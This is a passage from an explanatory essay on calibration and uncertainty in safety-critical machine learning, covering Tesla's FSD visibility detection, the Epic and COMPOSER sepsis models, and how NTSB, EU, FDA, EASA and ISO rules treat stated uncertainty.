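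In its July letter, NHTSA comes close to asking about uncertainty directly. It asks how FSD identifies poor visibility, and gives confidence scores and sensor monitoring as examples. It also asks how long FSD takes to recognise each condition, how soon it alerts the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise. Timing matters because even an accurate warning is useless if it comes half a second before a crash.

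Confidence scores alone may be a poor way to detect bad visibility. The experiments on unfamiliar inputs suggest that if glare hides a car completely, the network may predict an empty road with high confidence. A separate check on image quality could detect the glare without estimating a probability for any object, but it would need testing on real glare and fog, as would a Bayesian method.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

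Hospital software provides better evidence about calibration, because researchers can compare thousands of predictions with what happened to the patients. The best-known example is a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a form of logistic regression, not a neural network, so its failure isn't evidence against deterministic networks in particular.

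In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it was poorly calibrated and poor at ranking patients by risk. When a patient who developed sepsis was compared with one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score only 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76 to 83%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which about 840 involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

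Temperature scaling would have given doctors a more accurate idea of the risk, but it would not have found the missed cases, because it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Lowering the threshold would have caught more cases but also caused more false alarms, when seven out of eight alerts were already false.

COMPOSER, a later system at the University of California San Diego, does use a neural network to predict sepsis. It applies conformal prediction to identify patients whose records look unlike its training data, and withholds its prediction for them. In 2024, Boussina and colleagues compared 6,217 sepsis patients from before and after its introduction in two emergency departments. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower afterwards, a relative fall of 17%.

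That is more direct evidence of benefit than a low calibration error would be, and it shows that a network that can abstain can be useful in a hospital. But the study compared two periods, so other changes in care could explain part of the fall. It also didn't test the system with and without its ability to abstain, so we can't tell how much that ability contributed.

### What the rules ask for

After the Florida crash, the NTSB's main recommendation on driver assistance was that manufacturers prevent the systems from operating outside the conditions they were designed for. This rule doesn't depend on the system's confidence. Autopilot already had map data that identified the type of road, so Tesla could have made Autopilot unavailable on roads with crossing traffic. Such a rule is easier to check than a probability, but it works only for conditions that the manufacturer has foreseen and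 the car can recognise.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions must state the accuracy and how it was measured. The EU has postponed these duties, so they don't yet apply. The article doesn't mention calibration or uncertainty, so a provider could declare a network's accuracy without mentioning that the network was badly overconfident.

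The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers test performance in relevant groups of patients, which could expose problems that don't show in an overall average. The guidance isn't binding, so it can't by itself require calibration or stated uncertainty.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, comes closer to asking for stated uncertainty. Its concept paper on machine learning, updated in 2024, includes the objective that a system should be able to indicate how reliable its output is. That would help a pilot only if the indication were accurate, and a calibration test is needed to establish this. The paper is a step towards future rules and has no legal force.

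ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, extends existing road vehicle safety standards to AI. Manufacturers work out safety requirements for their own system and assemble evidence that it meets them. Those requirements could include a limit on calibration error. The Uber car would also have needed a requirement for what the planner does when the classification changes.

None of these documents requires Bayesian methods. A manufacturer can choose a single network with temperature scaling, an ensemble or a Bayesian network, as long as it can show that the whole system is safe enough for its intended use.
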